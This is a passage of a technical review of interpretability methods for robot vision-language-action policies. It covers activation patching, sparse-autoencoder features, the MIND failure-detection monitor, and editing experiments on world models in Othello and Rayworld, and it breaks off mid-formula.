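Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined which words matter and where they affect the action expert. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks and altered the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that were not in the scene, and leaving the instruction blank. For $M$, they used the error between the predicted denoising direction and the direction that leads to the demonstrated action.

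π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to blank instructions and especially to reversed directions, but weakly to general terms and absent objects. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect on GR00T as using a synonym. The effects in GR00T were concentrated in the early layers that read from the vision-language part, while those in π0.5 appeared in the earliest layers and again in some later ones.

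These results measure sensitivity to words rather than understanding. Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the prediction with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly turned right when told "right" instead of "left" would also show a large error. They did not run full rollouts with the altered instructions, which could distinguish understanding from mere sensitivity to words.

### When the cheaper approximation fails

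Patching every layer and token separately is expensive. For the 18 layers and 50 command tokens in π0.5's action expert, it would take 900 extra runs of the network for each example. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore did most of their analysis with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate all these effects at once:

$$\text{estimated effect}=(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{altered}})^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_\ell}M$$

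This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradient at the altered run. It assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the altered activation and the clean one. Suppose the output equals $a^2$, where the activation $a$ is 0 in the altered run and 1 in the clean run. The gradient at $a=0$ is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but actually swapping in the clean activation changes the output by 1.

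To check the approximation, Wulff and Cangelosi patched a selection of layers directly. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The worst errors had the wrong sign. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the gradient predicted positive effects of up to 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35.

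Direct patching still supported the finding that the early layers of π0.5 are sensitive to language, but a map of its layers based on gradients alone is unreliable. Both models generate commands by flow matching, so an evaluator cannot assume the gradient shortcut will work on one model because it worked on a similar one. A sample of direct patches on each new model would reveal the problem with modest extra work.

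### Interactions between two sites

Even exact patching can miss a cause if the evaluator changes only one activation at a time. Suppose two parts of a policy both encode the basket's location, and either one is enough to guide the arm. Patching either part alone has no effect because the other still guides the arm. An evaluator might conclude that neither part matters, although patching both would move the arm by five centimetres.

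Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a direct test. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the output when the first part has the replacement value $u$ and the second has $v$, with 0 standing for each part's original value. The interaction is

$$T=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0)$$

If the two effects add up, $T$ is zero. In the basket example, $T$ is $5-0-0+0=5$ centimetres. Ordinary patching does not usually give all four terms. If the first part feeds into the second, patching the first also changes the second, so the evaluator has to hold the second at its original value to measure $Y(u,0)$.

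The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of sites. Suppose one number describes each site, the connections between sites are linear, and the output is a cubic polynomial of these numbers. With two sites, the polynomial has 10 coefficients. Patching one site at a time can determine only 7 combinations of them, one for the starting value and three for each site, which leaves 30% of the polynomial undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and patching can determine only 16 combinations, which leaves 71% undetermined.

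How much this matters depends on the network. Kadu and colleagues ran the four-way test on a well-studied pair of attention components in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The interaction was typically 2.6% of the second component's usual effect, although the largest value in a run was typically 17%. Single-site results were therefore a good guide on average for this pair.

Confidence is less justified for robot policies, whose parts often receive overlapping information from several cameras and layers. In π0.5, patching one connection between the vision-language part and the action expert moved the path at most just over 35% of the way to the reference, while patching three neighbouring connections together moved it more than 70%. The individual effects may add up, or the connections may partly substitute for one another. An evaluator could use the four-way test to find out which is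 happening before ruling out a connection with a small effect.

### What patching adds on moved objects

LIBERO-PRO had already shown, without access to activations, that robot arms reach for an object's usual position when the object is no longer there. Grant and colleagues' injection experiments add little to this, because they would produce the same result in a policy that tracks objects perfectly.

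Some of the best evidence against simple replay is also behavioural. When Chen and colleagues moved a target object by 10 centimetres, π0.5 followed it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm reached for whichever object was near the target's usual place and adjusted its movement to that object's exact position in all nine trials. The policy used vision to guide the grasp but chose the wrong object. A developer who believed that π0.5 replays fixed coordinates might try to improve its visual tracking, although the more urgent fault is in how it selects a target.

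Chen and colleagues' patching supports this account by showing that activations from the vision-language part can redirect the arm. They then retrained the policy on scenes in which the same instruction required different movements, and average success with exchanged objects rose from 36% to 59%. The retraining did not require knowing which layers to change, so the behavioural diagnosis alone might have suggested it.

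Patching is also hard to apply to the simplest version of the failure, in which the arm makes the same movement whether the bottle is in its old or new position. Copying activations between these two runs cannot show which ones would send the arm to the new position, and $E$ is undefined because identical paths make its denominator zero. The evaluator needs a different run to copy from, such as one in which the policy picks up another object from the spot where the bottle now stands. If copying the location information from that run sends the arm to the bottle, the action expert can reach the new position, and the fault probably lies in the location it receives from the vision-language part.

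## Sparse autoencoders: naming features and explaining failures

Probes and activation patching both require the evaluator to decide in advance what to look for. A probe needs a labelled quantity, and patching needs two runs that differ in the factor being tested. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into a small number of parts, called features, without using labels. The evaluator then works out what each feature responds to. When a robot closes its gripper short of a bowl, the active features might indicate why.

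### Why single coordinates rarely have one meaning

A network usually represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so an activation can't simply be read one coordinate at a time. The network can do this by giving each quantity its own direction, with the directions sharing coordinates, which is called superposition.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the policy represents three features in it. The direction (1, 0) stands for the gripper closing, (−0.5, 0.87) for the arm descending and (−0.5, −0.87) for the bowl being in the air. If only the arm's descent is active, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). The first coordinate would also be −1 if only the bowl feature were active with strength 2, so that coordinate has no single meaning. But the dot products of the activation with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative ones to zero leaves 0, 2 and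 0, which identifies the descent and its strength.

This works only when few quantities are present at once. If all three had strength 2, their directions would cancel out and the activation would be (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE learns a large set of such directions, its dictionary, from recorded activations. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used SAEs to build MIND, a system that raises an alarm when a robot policy is failing and describes what went wrong. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ is active:

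$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \alpha_i(x)=\gamma_i f_i(x)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and the scale $\gamma_i$ are learned. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $u_i$, each of length one:

$$\hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i(x)$$

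The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, so the SAE has to rebuild each activation from a few features. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Many SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ strongest features instead.

For OpenVLA, MIND's SAE turns the 4,096 coordinates of layer 20 into 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are active at a time. Ahmed and colleagues fitted it to each token's vector separately, so the token where a feature is active helps us interpret it. A feature active at a command token probably concerns the coming movement, while one active at an image patch probably concerns that part of the scene. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, the SAE's reconstruction left 22.3% of the variance unexplained in new starting layouts.

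### Reading a failure from six features

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented dictionary of six features. The arm is descending towards a black bowl, and the features have these values:

| Name of feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

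The robot's gripper is about to close, but the policy's "gripper near the bowl" feature is inactive. Someone watching would see the gripper close on empty air and could not tell whether the policy had misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the policy had mistakenly judged the bowl to be within reach, the feature should have been active. Because it is inactive, MIND would report that the policy decided to close too early.

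This inference depends on how the features get their names. Ahmed and colleagues drew up a list of concepts in advance, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with them. For a feature that is active on the set of vectors $F$ and a concept that is true on the set $X$, they compute

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap X|}{|F|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap X|}{|X|}$$

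A feature can take a concept's name if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and it was active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature takes the name of the one with the highest recall.

Suppose the gripper is near the bowl on 1,000 vectors, and a feature is active on 100 vectors, 95 of them among those 1,000. Its precision is 0.95, so it is named "gripper near the bowl", but its recall is only 0.095 because it is inactive on the other 905. Its inactivity is therefore weak evidence that the policy does not represent the gripper as near the bowl. Several features can share a name and together cover more of the 1,000 vectors, but they can still miss many. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that linear probes could read every concept on their list from the activations, although many of these concepts had no named feature. They nonetheless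 instruct the language model that writes MIND's reports to say that the policy did not represent a concept if no feature with that name is active.

The naming rule also compares features with the true state of the scene rather than with what the policy computes about it. A feature that became active whenever the policy wrongly computed that the bowl was within reach would have lower precision and might lose its name. The rule therefore tends to discard the features that would best reveal such errors.

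The names hold up well on new data. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues chose them on nine tasks with 12 starting layouts each, then tested them on eight more layouts and a tenth task. To pass, a name had to meet the same thresholds again, and its feature had to be active in at least five episodes. They applied the same rule to single coordinates, neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an SAE fitted to an untrained copy of the policy, and no names from these passed. On π0.5, features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, while single coordinates covered 13 to 16.

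### What happens when a feature is held on

A reliable name shows when a feature is active, but not whether the policy uses it. To test whether it does, Ahmed and colleagues clamped one feature at a time, which means they held it at a fixed value while the robot ran. They set that value to 1.5 times the largest the feature had reached during fitting.

On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 concepts about arm movement. The share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%, and for the concepts with a measured distance, the arm ended up 5–22 cm from its usual path within 20 steps. Clamping other features or adding random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Directions fitted to the labels with a probe worked about as well as the features, so the SAE did not provide stronger control. Because the experiment tested only arm-movement concepts, it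 gives no causal support to features such as "gripper closing next" and "gripper near the bowl", on which the early-closing diagnosis depends.

On π0.5, clamping a feature often had the opposite effect to its name. Clamping the feature named for movement in the +x direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Clamping a feature more loosely associated with movement in the −x direction raised that share to 100%, and the robot then failed every time. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the names are still correct, because probes trained on the labels also point the wrong way, so the reversal must come from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. Even if they are right, a developer who tried to correct a movement by strengthening the feature named for it would often make the movement worse.

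### From an alarm to an explanation

At each step, MIND records five numbers for every named feature: whether it is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. In the basic version, a linear model with weights $w$ turns this record $z$ into a failure score $s$. If $\bar z$ is the average record and $\bar s$ the average score in successful runs, then

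$$s-\bar s=\sum_j w_j(z_j-\bar z_j)$$

The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per number. For example, suppose "gripper closing next" is usually active in 10% of recent frames but is now active in 60%, and its weight is 4. It adds 4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2 to the score. MIND adds up the contributions for each concept. It gives a language model the largest totals and a timeline of when each concept's features were active, and the language model writes a short diagnosis.

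Ahmed and colleagues moved objects by up to 13 centimetres and rotated them by up to 45° to get enough failures from π0.5 in simulation. On 77 failed and 88 successful rollouts, MIND tied with a monitor that read the full activations. Their ROC-AUCs were 0.991 and 0.988, and the uncertainty in each figure is larger than the difference. MIND had false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts, compared with 6% for the other monitor, but this is a difference of only two or three rollouts. MIND also raised the alarm sooner, typically 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor.

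Restricting the monitor to named features therefore did not reduce its accuracy. However, the 0.991 came from a tree-based model rather than the linear one, so the exact split into contributions does not apply to it. On OpenVLA, the linear version also matched the full activations, scoring between 0.89 and 1.00 depending on the suite.

### Checking explanations against the true cause

Even an exact breakdown of the score explains only why the alarm went off, not why the robot failed. In one OpenVLA failure, the largest contribution (32%) came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but whose activity had dropped, which reveals little about the cause of the failure. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30%.

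Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the explanations were stable by refitting the monitor 20 times on resampled data. The leading concept typically stayed among the top three in 90% to 95% of the refits. They also compared the language model's answers about events such as grasping and placing with the record of active features, and 85% to 89% of the answers matched. These checks would catch an erratic monitor or a language model that invents things, but a stable and faithful summary can still give the wrong cause.

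A third check compared the diagnosed failure type with what happened according to the simulator or, for the physical robot, automatic labels. The table also gives the score of a simple rule applied to the same record without a language model.

| Failures | Diagnosis correct | Simple rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial suite | 2 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, Object suite | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
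| OpenVLA, Goal suite | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| π0.5, simulation | 33% | 36% |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Overall, MIND identified the failure type correctly in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to its concept list, which does not cover the stages of a task in enough detail to separate the types. This is plausible, since the simple rule did no better.

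Correctly identifying the type of failure would still not confirm its internal cause. The simulator can show that the robot never grasped the bowl, but not whether it closed its gripper early because of a poor decision or a poor position estimate. A direct test would be to suppress the "gripper closing next" feature in a failing run until the gripper reaches the bowl, then check whether the robot succeeds. Ahmed and colleagues used clamping to move the arm, but did not try to correct failing runs this way.

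### The physical robot

Ahmed and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real Franka arm with a robotic hand. In one task, it had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and it failed in 11 of 19 attempts. In the other, it had to stack two cups inside a third, and it failed in 14 of 22. MIND's standard monitor had a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on the first task and 0.60 on the second, similar to the scores from the full activations (0.74 and 0.61). With so few attempts, none of these scores is clearly better than guessing.

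The best of several variants reached 0.84 on the pot-and-lid task. It caught eight of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in eight successes. The researchers had fixed the variants beforehand but picked the best one afterwards, so the score is probably somewhat inflated.

They attribute the weak results to short recordings. The operator stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% in the OpenVLA simulations. The small number of attempts seems less important, because the monitor's median score was still between 0.86 and 1.00 when they cut the OpenVLA data down to the same number of rollouts. They did not clamp features on the physical robot, so they have not tested whether the policy uses those features there.

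### Do features capture skills or single episodes?

A feature that responds to grasping in general can help explain many failures, while one that responds only to a particular demonstration explains little. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that most features in π0.5 and OpenVLA were tied to particular demonstrations. For each feature, they measured the share of episodes in which it was active, how often it switched on per episode, how long it stayed on and how strong it became. A general grasping feature might be active in half of all episodes and switch on briefly at each grasp, whereas a memorised feature might stay on throughout a few nearly identical episodes. The team labelled a sample of features by hand and trained a classifier on these measures to sort the rest.

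According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary of these results, at most one feature in ten counted as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. Swann and colleagues found that general features were more common after training on large, varied datasets, and that fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation. This fits the behavioural tests, in which policies fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations often failed once objects moved. Some general features also influenced the robot's behaviour in ways that matched their meaning, across different tasks and scenes.

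Ahmed and colleagues argue that the shortage of general features comes from the method. They say Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a frame into one vector before fitting the SAE, and had a person name the features without testing the names on other episodes. MIND keeps the tokens separate when fitting the SAE and finds features whose names remain accurate in new episodes.

Averaging could well hide general features, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test this by fitting an SAE to averaged activations. The two studies also differ in SAE width. Swann and colleagues' SAEs had only as many features as the layer had coordinates, because wider ones left more features unused and were no easier to interpret, while MIND's had four times as many. Width can matter, as Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*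 that sparsity and wide dictionaries contributed most to giving each unit a single meaning.

The standards for generality also differ. Swann and colleagues' general features were typically active in 20% to 90% of episodes, whereas a MIND feature can keep its name if it is active in only five episodes. Even by this easier standard, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 OpenVLA features, or about one in 280, kept a name for a state or decision in new starting layouts. That is no more than the share Swann and colleagues classed as general. Some of the unnamed features may track general concepts missing from the list, so they are not necessarily memorised. But most could still be specific to particular episodes, so the two results conflict less than Ahmed and colleagues suggest.

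Researchers could settle much of this by fitting averaged and per-token SAEs of the same width to the same activations and applying both standards to each. The answer matters beyond these two studies because *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses Swann and colleagues' measures to compare VLAs with world action models.

### What averaging removes

Grant and colleagues provide the best evidence that averaging over tokens discards important information. They replaced the activations in a running policy with an SAE's reconstruction of them. One kind of SAE reconstructed each token separately, while the other reconstructed the average over tokens and copied it to every position. The table gives LIBERO success rates in per cent, averaged over layers and suites.

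| Model | No SAE | Each token separately | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 (action module) | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

π0.5 almost stopped working with averaging, although the SAE's reconstructions had an $R^2$ above 0.95. An SAE can rebuild an average very accurately after the averaging has removed the differences between tokens. If two command tokens had activations of 1 and −1, their average would be 0, and a perfect reconstruction of 0 would preserve nothing about either. In π0.5, these differences separate approaching an object from handling it and finishing the task.

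This makes Ahmed and colleagues' explanation more plausible for π0.5, but doesn't confirm it. Grant and colleagues overwrote the policy's activations, while Swann and colleagues read them to classify features and added directions to them to steer the robot. When Grant and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edit, averaging did far less damage in small tests on three other models. In GR00T N1.5, for example, success rose from 2% to 82%. They did not try this on π0.5.

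Fitting each token separately does not guarantee a usable SAE either. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) fitted an SAE this way to layer 16 of OpenVLA in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, and its reconstructions captured 99.9% of the variance. Replacing the original activations with these reconstructions still reduced the policy's success rate from 68% to zero. OpenVLA outputs commands as discrete tokens, so a small reconstruction error can change the command, and the errors build up as the robot moves. Evaluators should therefore run the policy with the reconstructions in place before assuming that an SAE's features capture what the policy needs.

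### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues looked for important features without a list of concepts. They found the points where the arm's path changed and grouped similar points within each task using the camera images, the robot's state and the time. The groups corresponded to events such as making contact or releasing an object. The researchers then ranked features by how sharply each feature's activity changed at these events.

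Features in the last layer of OpenVLA were ranked by the timing of their activity. Setting each of the top five to zero in turn reduced success by an average of 19.2 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for the features that were most active overall and no drop for random ones. The timing of a feature's activity was therefore a better guide to its importance than the strength of that activity.

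The ranking was less useful on π0.5. Setting single features to zero in the vision-language part had little effect, perhaps because other features carry the same information. In the action expert, zeroing nearly any of the highly ranked features reduced success to almost zero, even when the feature had been chosen only for being very active. If removing a feature makes every task fail, that feature does little to explain why one particular attempt failed. Grant and colleagues also found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model.

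Smaller changes can be more informative. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in π0.5's action expert by 50%, the arm lifted a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 20 trials. Another feature, which they picked at random, raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres on a different task. Both features clearly affect how high the arm goes, but they found the second without using the ranking.

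This method finds events from the arm's path, so it misses those that don't change the path, such as an object slipping in the gripper. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the meaning of individual features is unclear, even when the event is easy to describe.

### Causes that are not on the list

MIND can describe a failure only in terms of its list, which covers the gripper, the arm's movement, the stage of the task and contact with objects. If glare on the bowl caused the policy to fail, MIND might correctly report that the robot never grasped the bowl, but it could not identify the glare as the cause. If the glare also made the gripper close early, the report would attribute the failure to the closing decision, even though the glare caused that decision.

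MIND leaves out every feature without a name, so the monitor may not receive the features that could reveal an unexpected cause. On π0.5, it used 4,425 of 36,864 features, or about 12%. A longer list of names would help only with causes that someone has thought of and can label in every frame.

An evaluator could instead find the unnamed features whose activity differs most between successful and failed rollouts, then examine the frames where they are active. If one responded to glare, the evaluator could add glare to a scene the robot normally handles well and run new trials.

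## Why interventions are harder on video and sensor data than on text

An evaluator who changes "left" to "right" in an instruction gets two inputs that differ in one word. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a typical pair from language-model research, "The manager" and "The managers", where the added "s" changes the correct next word from "is" to "are". Moving a cup ten centimetres in a video changes much more. The cup's shadow moves, the cup hides a different part of the table, and every later frame has to show it in its new place. If the evaluator copies activations from one video to the other and the robot acts differently, any of these changes could be responsible.

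Many patching experiments on VLAs avoid the problem by changing the instruction but not the images. That works for studying how a policy chooses an object but not how it locates one.

### Building a pair of videos

In a simulator, the evaluator can change the cup's coordinates and render the scene again, with shadows and later frames that match the new position. With recordings of a real robot, the evaluator has to edit the pixels or move the cup and film a second run. An edited video may contain flaws, such as a misplaced shadow, and the network may respond to those instead of the cup. A second recording will also differ slightly in lighting, camera noise and the arm's movement. Pairs that differ only in the cup's position and its effects therefore come mostly from simulation, and an evaluator still has to check that the model treats real images the same way.

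The evaluator also has to decide how far to move the cup, because position is continuous, unlike a choice between words. A shift of one millimetre may not noticeably change any pixel, while a shift of half a metre may produce a scene unlike anything in the training data. An effect measured at one distance may not hold at another, so a careful experiment should test several distances.

Information about the cup is also spread over many activations. The video encoder VideoMAE turns a 16-frame clip into 1,568 tokens, and the cup may affect hundreds of them. Replacing one token at a time can therefore miss a cause, as can patching only one of two redundant parts of a policy. Mueller recommends also adding an activation where it is normally absent, to test whether it can produce the effect by itself.

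Interventions are also harder on robots because a robot's actions change what its cameras record next. Suppose an edit sends the arm left during one action chunk. The cameras then show the arm further left, so the activations for the next chunk differ from those in the unedited run partly because of the new view. Activations recorded in another run may also no longer fit the scene. Measuring only the first chunk avoids this, but it doesn't show whether the robot would have recovered.

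### Touch and other sensors

Altered inputs are even harder to define for touch. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that a touch signal may be an image, a force along three axes or a grid of pressures, depending on the type of sensor. An alteration designed for one type has no direct equivalent on another. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026) adds that raw readings encode contact and slip only implicitly. To turn a recording of a firm grip into one of a slipping grip, an evaluator would need to know how slip affects that sensor's readings over time. Slip also produces signals that last only a few milliseconds, so policies that read their sensors 10 to 60 times a second miss them.

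Experiments that edit the activations of tactile models seem to be rare. For example, *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) instead probes a tactile encoder, LingBot-Touch, for the physics of contact. It then compares robot policies trained without touch, with the raw touch signal, and with the encoder's output. This comparison can show whether the encoder helps a robot, but not whether the policy uses the physical quantities found by probing.

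On a robot with several sensors, changes to the data also have to be consistent across sensors. If an evaluator moves a cup in the camera image, the depth camera or lidar data should show it at its new distance. If they change a joint reading, the images should show the arm in its new position, and any wrist camera's view should shift to match. Altering only one sensor's data tests how the policy handles conflicting sensors, not how it responds to the intended change.

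### The same network trained on two worlds

Even with a perfect simulator, edits can fail for reasons that depend on what the network learned. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) studied this in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* by training the same eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million parameters, on two very different simulated worlds.

One example was the board game Othello. Players take turns placing tokens on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must enclose a line of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. The network received only the sequence of moves and learned to predict the next one. An edit to the network's internal representation of the board changed the colour of one token, which should change the moves it predicts.

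The other was Rayworld, in which two discs move in straight lines across a flat area. A fixed observer sends out 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it misses both. Each frame is a row of these brightness values, and the network learned to predict the next frame. An edit moved one disc to a random position.

The researchers compared three ways of making each edit. Let $z$ be the activation at one layer, $s^*$ the desired state of the world, and $f_{\text{lin}}(z)=Wz+b$ a linear probe that predicts the state from the activation. The first editor makes the smallest change that moves the probe's reading to the target:

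$$z^*=z+\alpha W^{+}\left(s^*-f_{\text{lin}}(z)\right)$$

The pseudoinverse of $W$, written $W^{+}$, converts a desired change in the reading into a change in the activation. With $\alpha=1$, the reading matches the target exactly. For a single quantity, this is essentially the correction that Buurmeijer and colleagues used to control π0.5.

Gradient steering uses a small neural network, $f_{\text{MLP}}$, as the probe. It takes 100 small steps that reduce the error $\mathcal L$ between the probe's reading and the target, and repeats this at every later layer:

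$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\nabla_z\,\mathcal L\left(f_{\text{MLP}}(z),\,s^*\right)$$

The inverse map works in the opposite direction from a probe. A neural network $g$ learns to predict the activation from the state of the simulator, and its output replaces the activation entirely:

$$z^*=g(s^*)$$

Because both worlds have simulators, Brodjian and colleagues could compare the network's next prediction with the correct one. They measured its error relative to the unedited world, $e_0$, and to the edited world, $e_1$, using only the rays or squares that the edit should affect:

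$$\text{edit index}=\frac{e_0-e_1}{e_0+e_1}$$

The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it matches the unedited one. For example, if $e_0$ is 0.4 and $e_1$ is 0.1, the index is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.5 = +0.6. An edit counted as successful if its index was at least +0.4 and it reduced the error over the whole output by at least a quarter. The table shows each editor's index, averaged over 1,000 edits. The probe score is $R^2$ for exact positions and a similar measure based on the error rate for the other rows.

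| World | Linear probe score | Linear-probe edit | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, tokens placed next to one's own | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, tokens never change colour | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays, exact positions | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, exact positions | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
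| Rayworld, 5 rays, positions in 14 bins | 0.926 | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

Probes could decode the state in both Othello and Rayworld, but edits based on them failed for Rayworld's exact positions, while the inverse map succeeded. The type of input did not explain the difference, because a Rayworld network that read and predicted whole frames as tokens, as the Othello network did with moves, gave the same pattern. Making the positions easier to see did not help either. With five observers around the discs, probes predicted the state with an $R^2$ above 0.97, but neither kind of probe-based edit had an index above +0.02.

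Dividing the positions into bins helped, especially when each bin grouped positions that look the same to the observer. This suggests that the network's activations are organised around what the observer sees rather than around the discs' coordinates.

In the version of Othello in which tokens never change colour, each square always holds the same colour once someone has played on it. The probes scored perfectly, even on an untrained network, but no edit worked because the network had never needed to represent colour separately from the square. A robot policy trained with the basket always in the same place could have the same problem. A probe would predict the basket's position perfectly, but the policy might have no separate representation of that position for an evaluator to edit.

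### Why a failed edit does not show that the state is missing

In Rayworld, the linear-probe edit with $\alpha=1$ moved the probe's reading exactly to the disc's new position, but the disc hardly moved in the predicted frame. The inverse map shows that another activation at the same layers does make the network predict the disc in its new place. It would therefore be premature to conclude from the linear-probe edit alone that the network does not use or represent the position.

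For example, suppose an activation has two numbers that both follow a disc's position, the second with slightly more noise. At position 2, the activation is about (2, 2). The best probe reads only the first number, because the second adds nothing but noise. To move the disc to position 5, the editor changes the activation to (5, 2). If later layers use only the second number, the prediction stays the same even though the probe now reads 5. The inverse map has learned what activations usually look like at position 5, so it writes (5, 5) instead, and the prediction changes.

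An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. In standard Othello, the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth layers. Brodjian and colleagues infer that the earlier layers are still computing the board state from the moves, and that the later ones have already started turning it into a prediction. In Rayworld, the map worked from the third layer onwards.

But a successful edit doesn't prove that the network tracks positions as a simulator would. When the researchers passed Rayworld activations straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared by the third layer, where the inverse map also began to work. They suggest that the network shifts recent frames forward and refines the result, without computing where the discs are in two dimensions. If so, the inverse map works by writing a partly finished picture. One result supports this explanation: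 a separate network of the same size that only drew the next frame from the simulator's state scored about as well (+0.61).

The most successful edit was ordinary activation patching with a complete altered input. The researchers simulated the edited world's whole history, ran the network on it and copied the resulting activation into the original run, which gave an index of +0.91. Altering only the last frame gave −0.09, altering the last two gave +0.36, and altering the last three gave +0.63. Moving a cup in a single frame of a robot's video could be just as ineffective, because the earlier frames would still show the cup in its original position.

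When a probe-based edit fails, evaluators who have a simulator can patch in activations from a simulated run at the same layer. If the patch changes the output correctly, the layer can support the edit, and the problem is the probe's direction.

Brodjian and colleagues also found a way to make the state easier to edit. A network needs to keep only the information about the past that its predictions require, and with one fixed observer that may be less than the discs' full positions. The researchers therefore trained a version with 8 rays that received the next observer's position only after computing its activation, so the activation had to work for every possible viewpoint. The index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for linear-probe edits and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller and both editors still failed.

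A similar demand applies to world models that predict the results of many possible actions, because the next action isn't known in advance. The researchers suggest that this demand could also make the models' state easier to edit, but they did not test this idea.

### Positive results and how researchers scored them

Other studies have reported successful edits, but mostly with easier tests. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two world models, DIAMOND and IRIS, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. Linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an $R^2$ of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, and scored 0.97 or more in Pong.

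To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang shifted its activations along the probes' directions in Breakout. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses the representations.

However, the experiment measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball or paddle appeared in the right place. Pushing an activation further in almost any direction tends to change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The result is therefore compatible with the failures in Rayworld, where Brodjian and colleagues required the prediction to match the edited world.

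*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* reports an even clearer effect in VideoMAE, though for judgements of plausibility rather than motion. A linear probe at layer 5 classifies videos as possible or impossible, and the method adds a multiple of the probe's direction to every token. A push of size 5 raised the average probability that the probe assigned to "impossible" from 0.595 to 1.0, and a push the other way reduced it to about zero.

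The same probe supplied the direction and scored the result, so this was bound to happen. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $x$ the average activation, adding $\alpha w/\lVert w\rVert$ changes the score to

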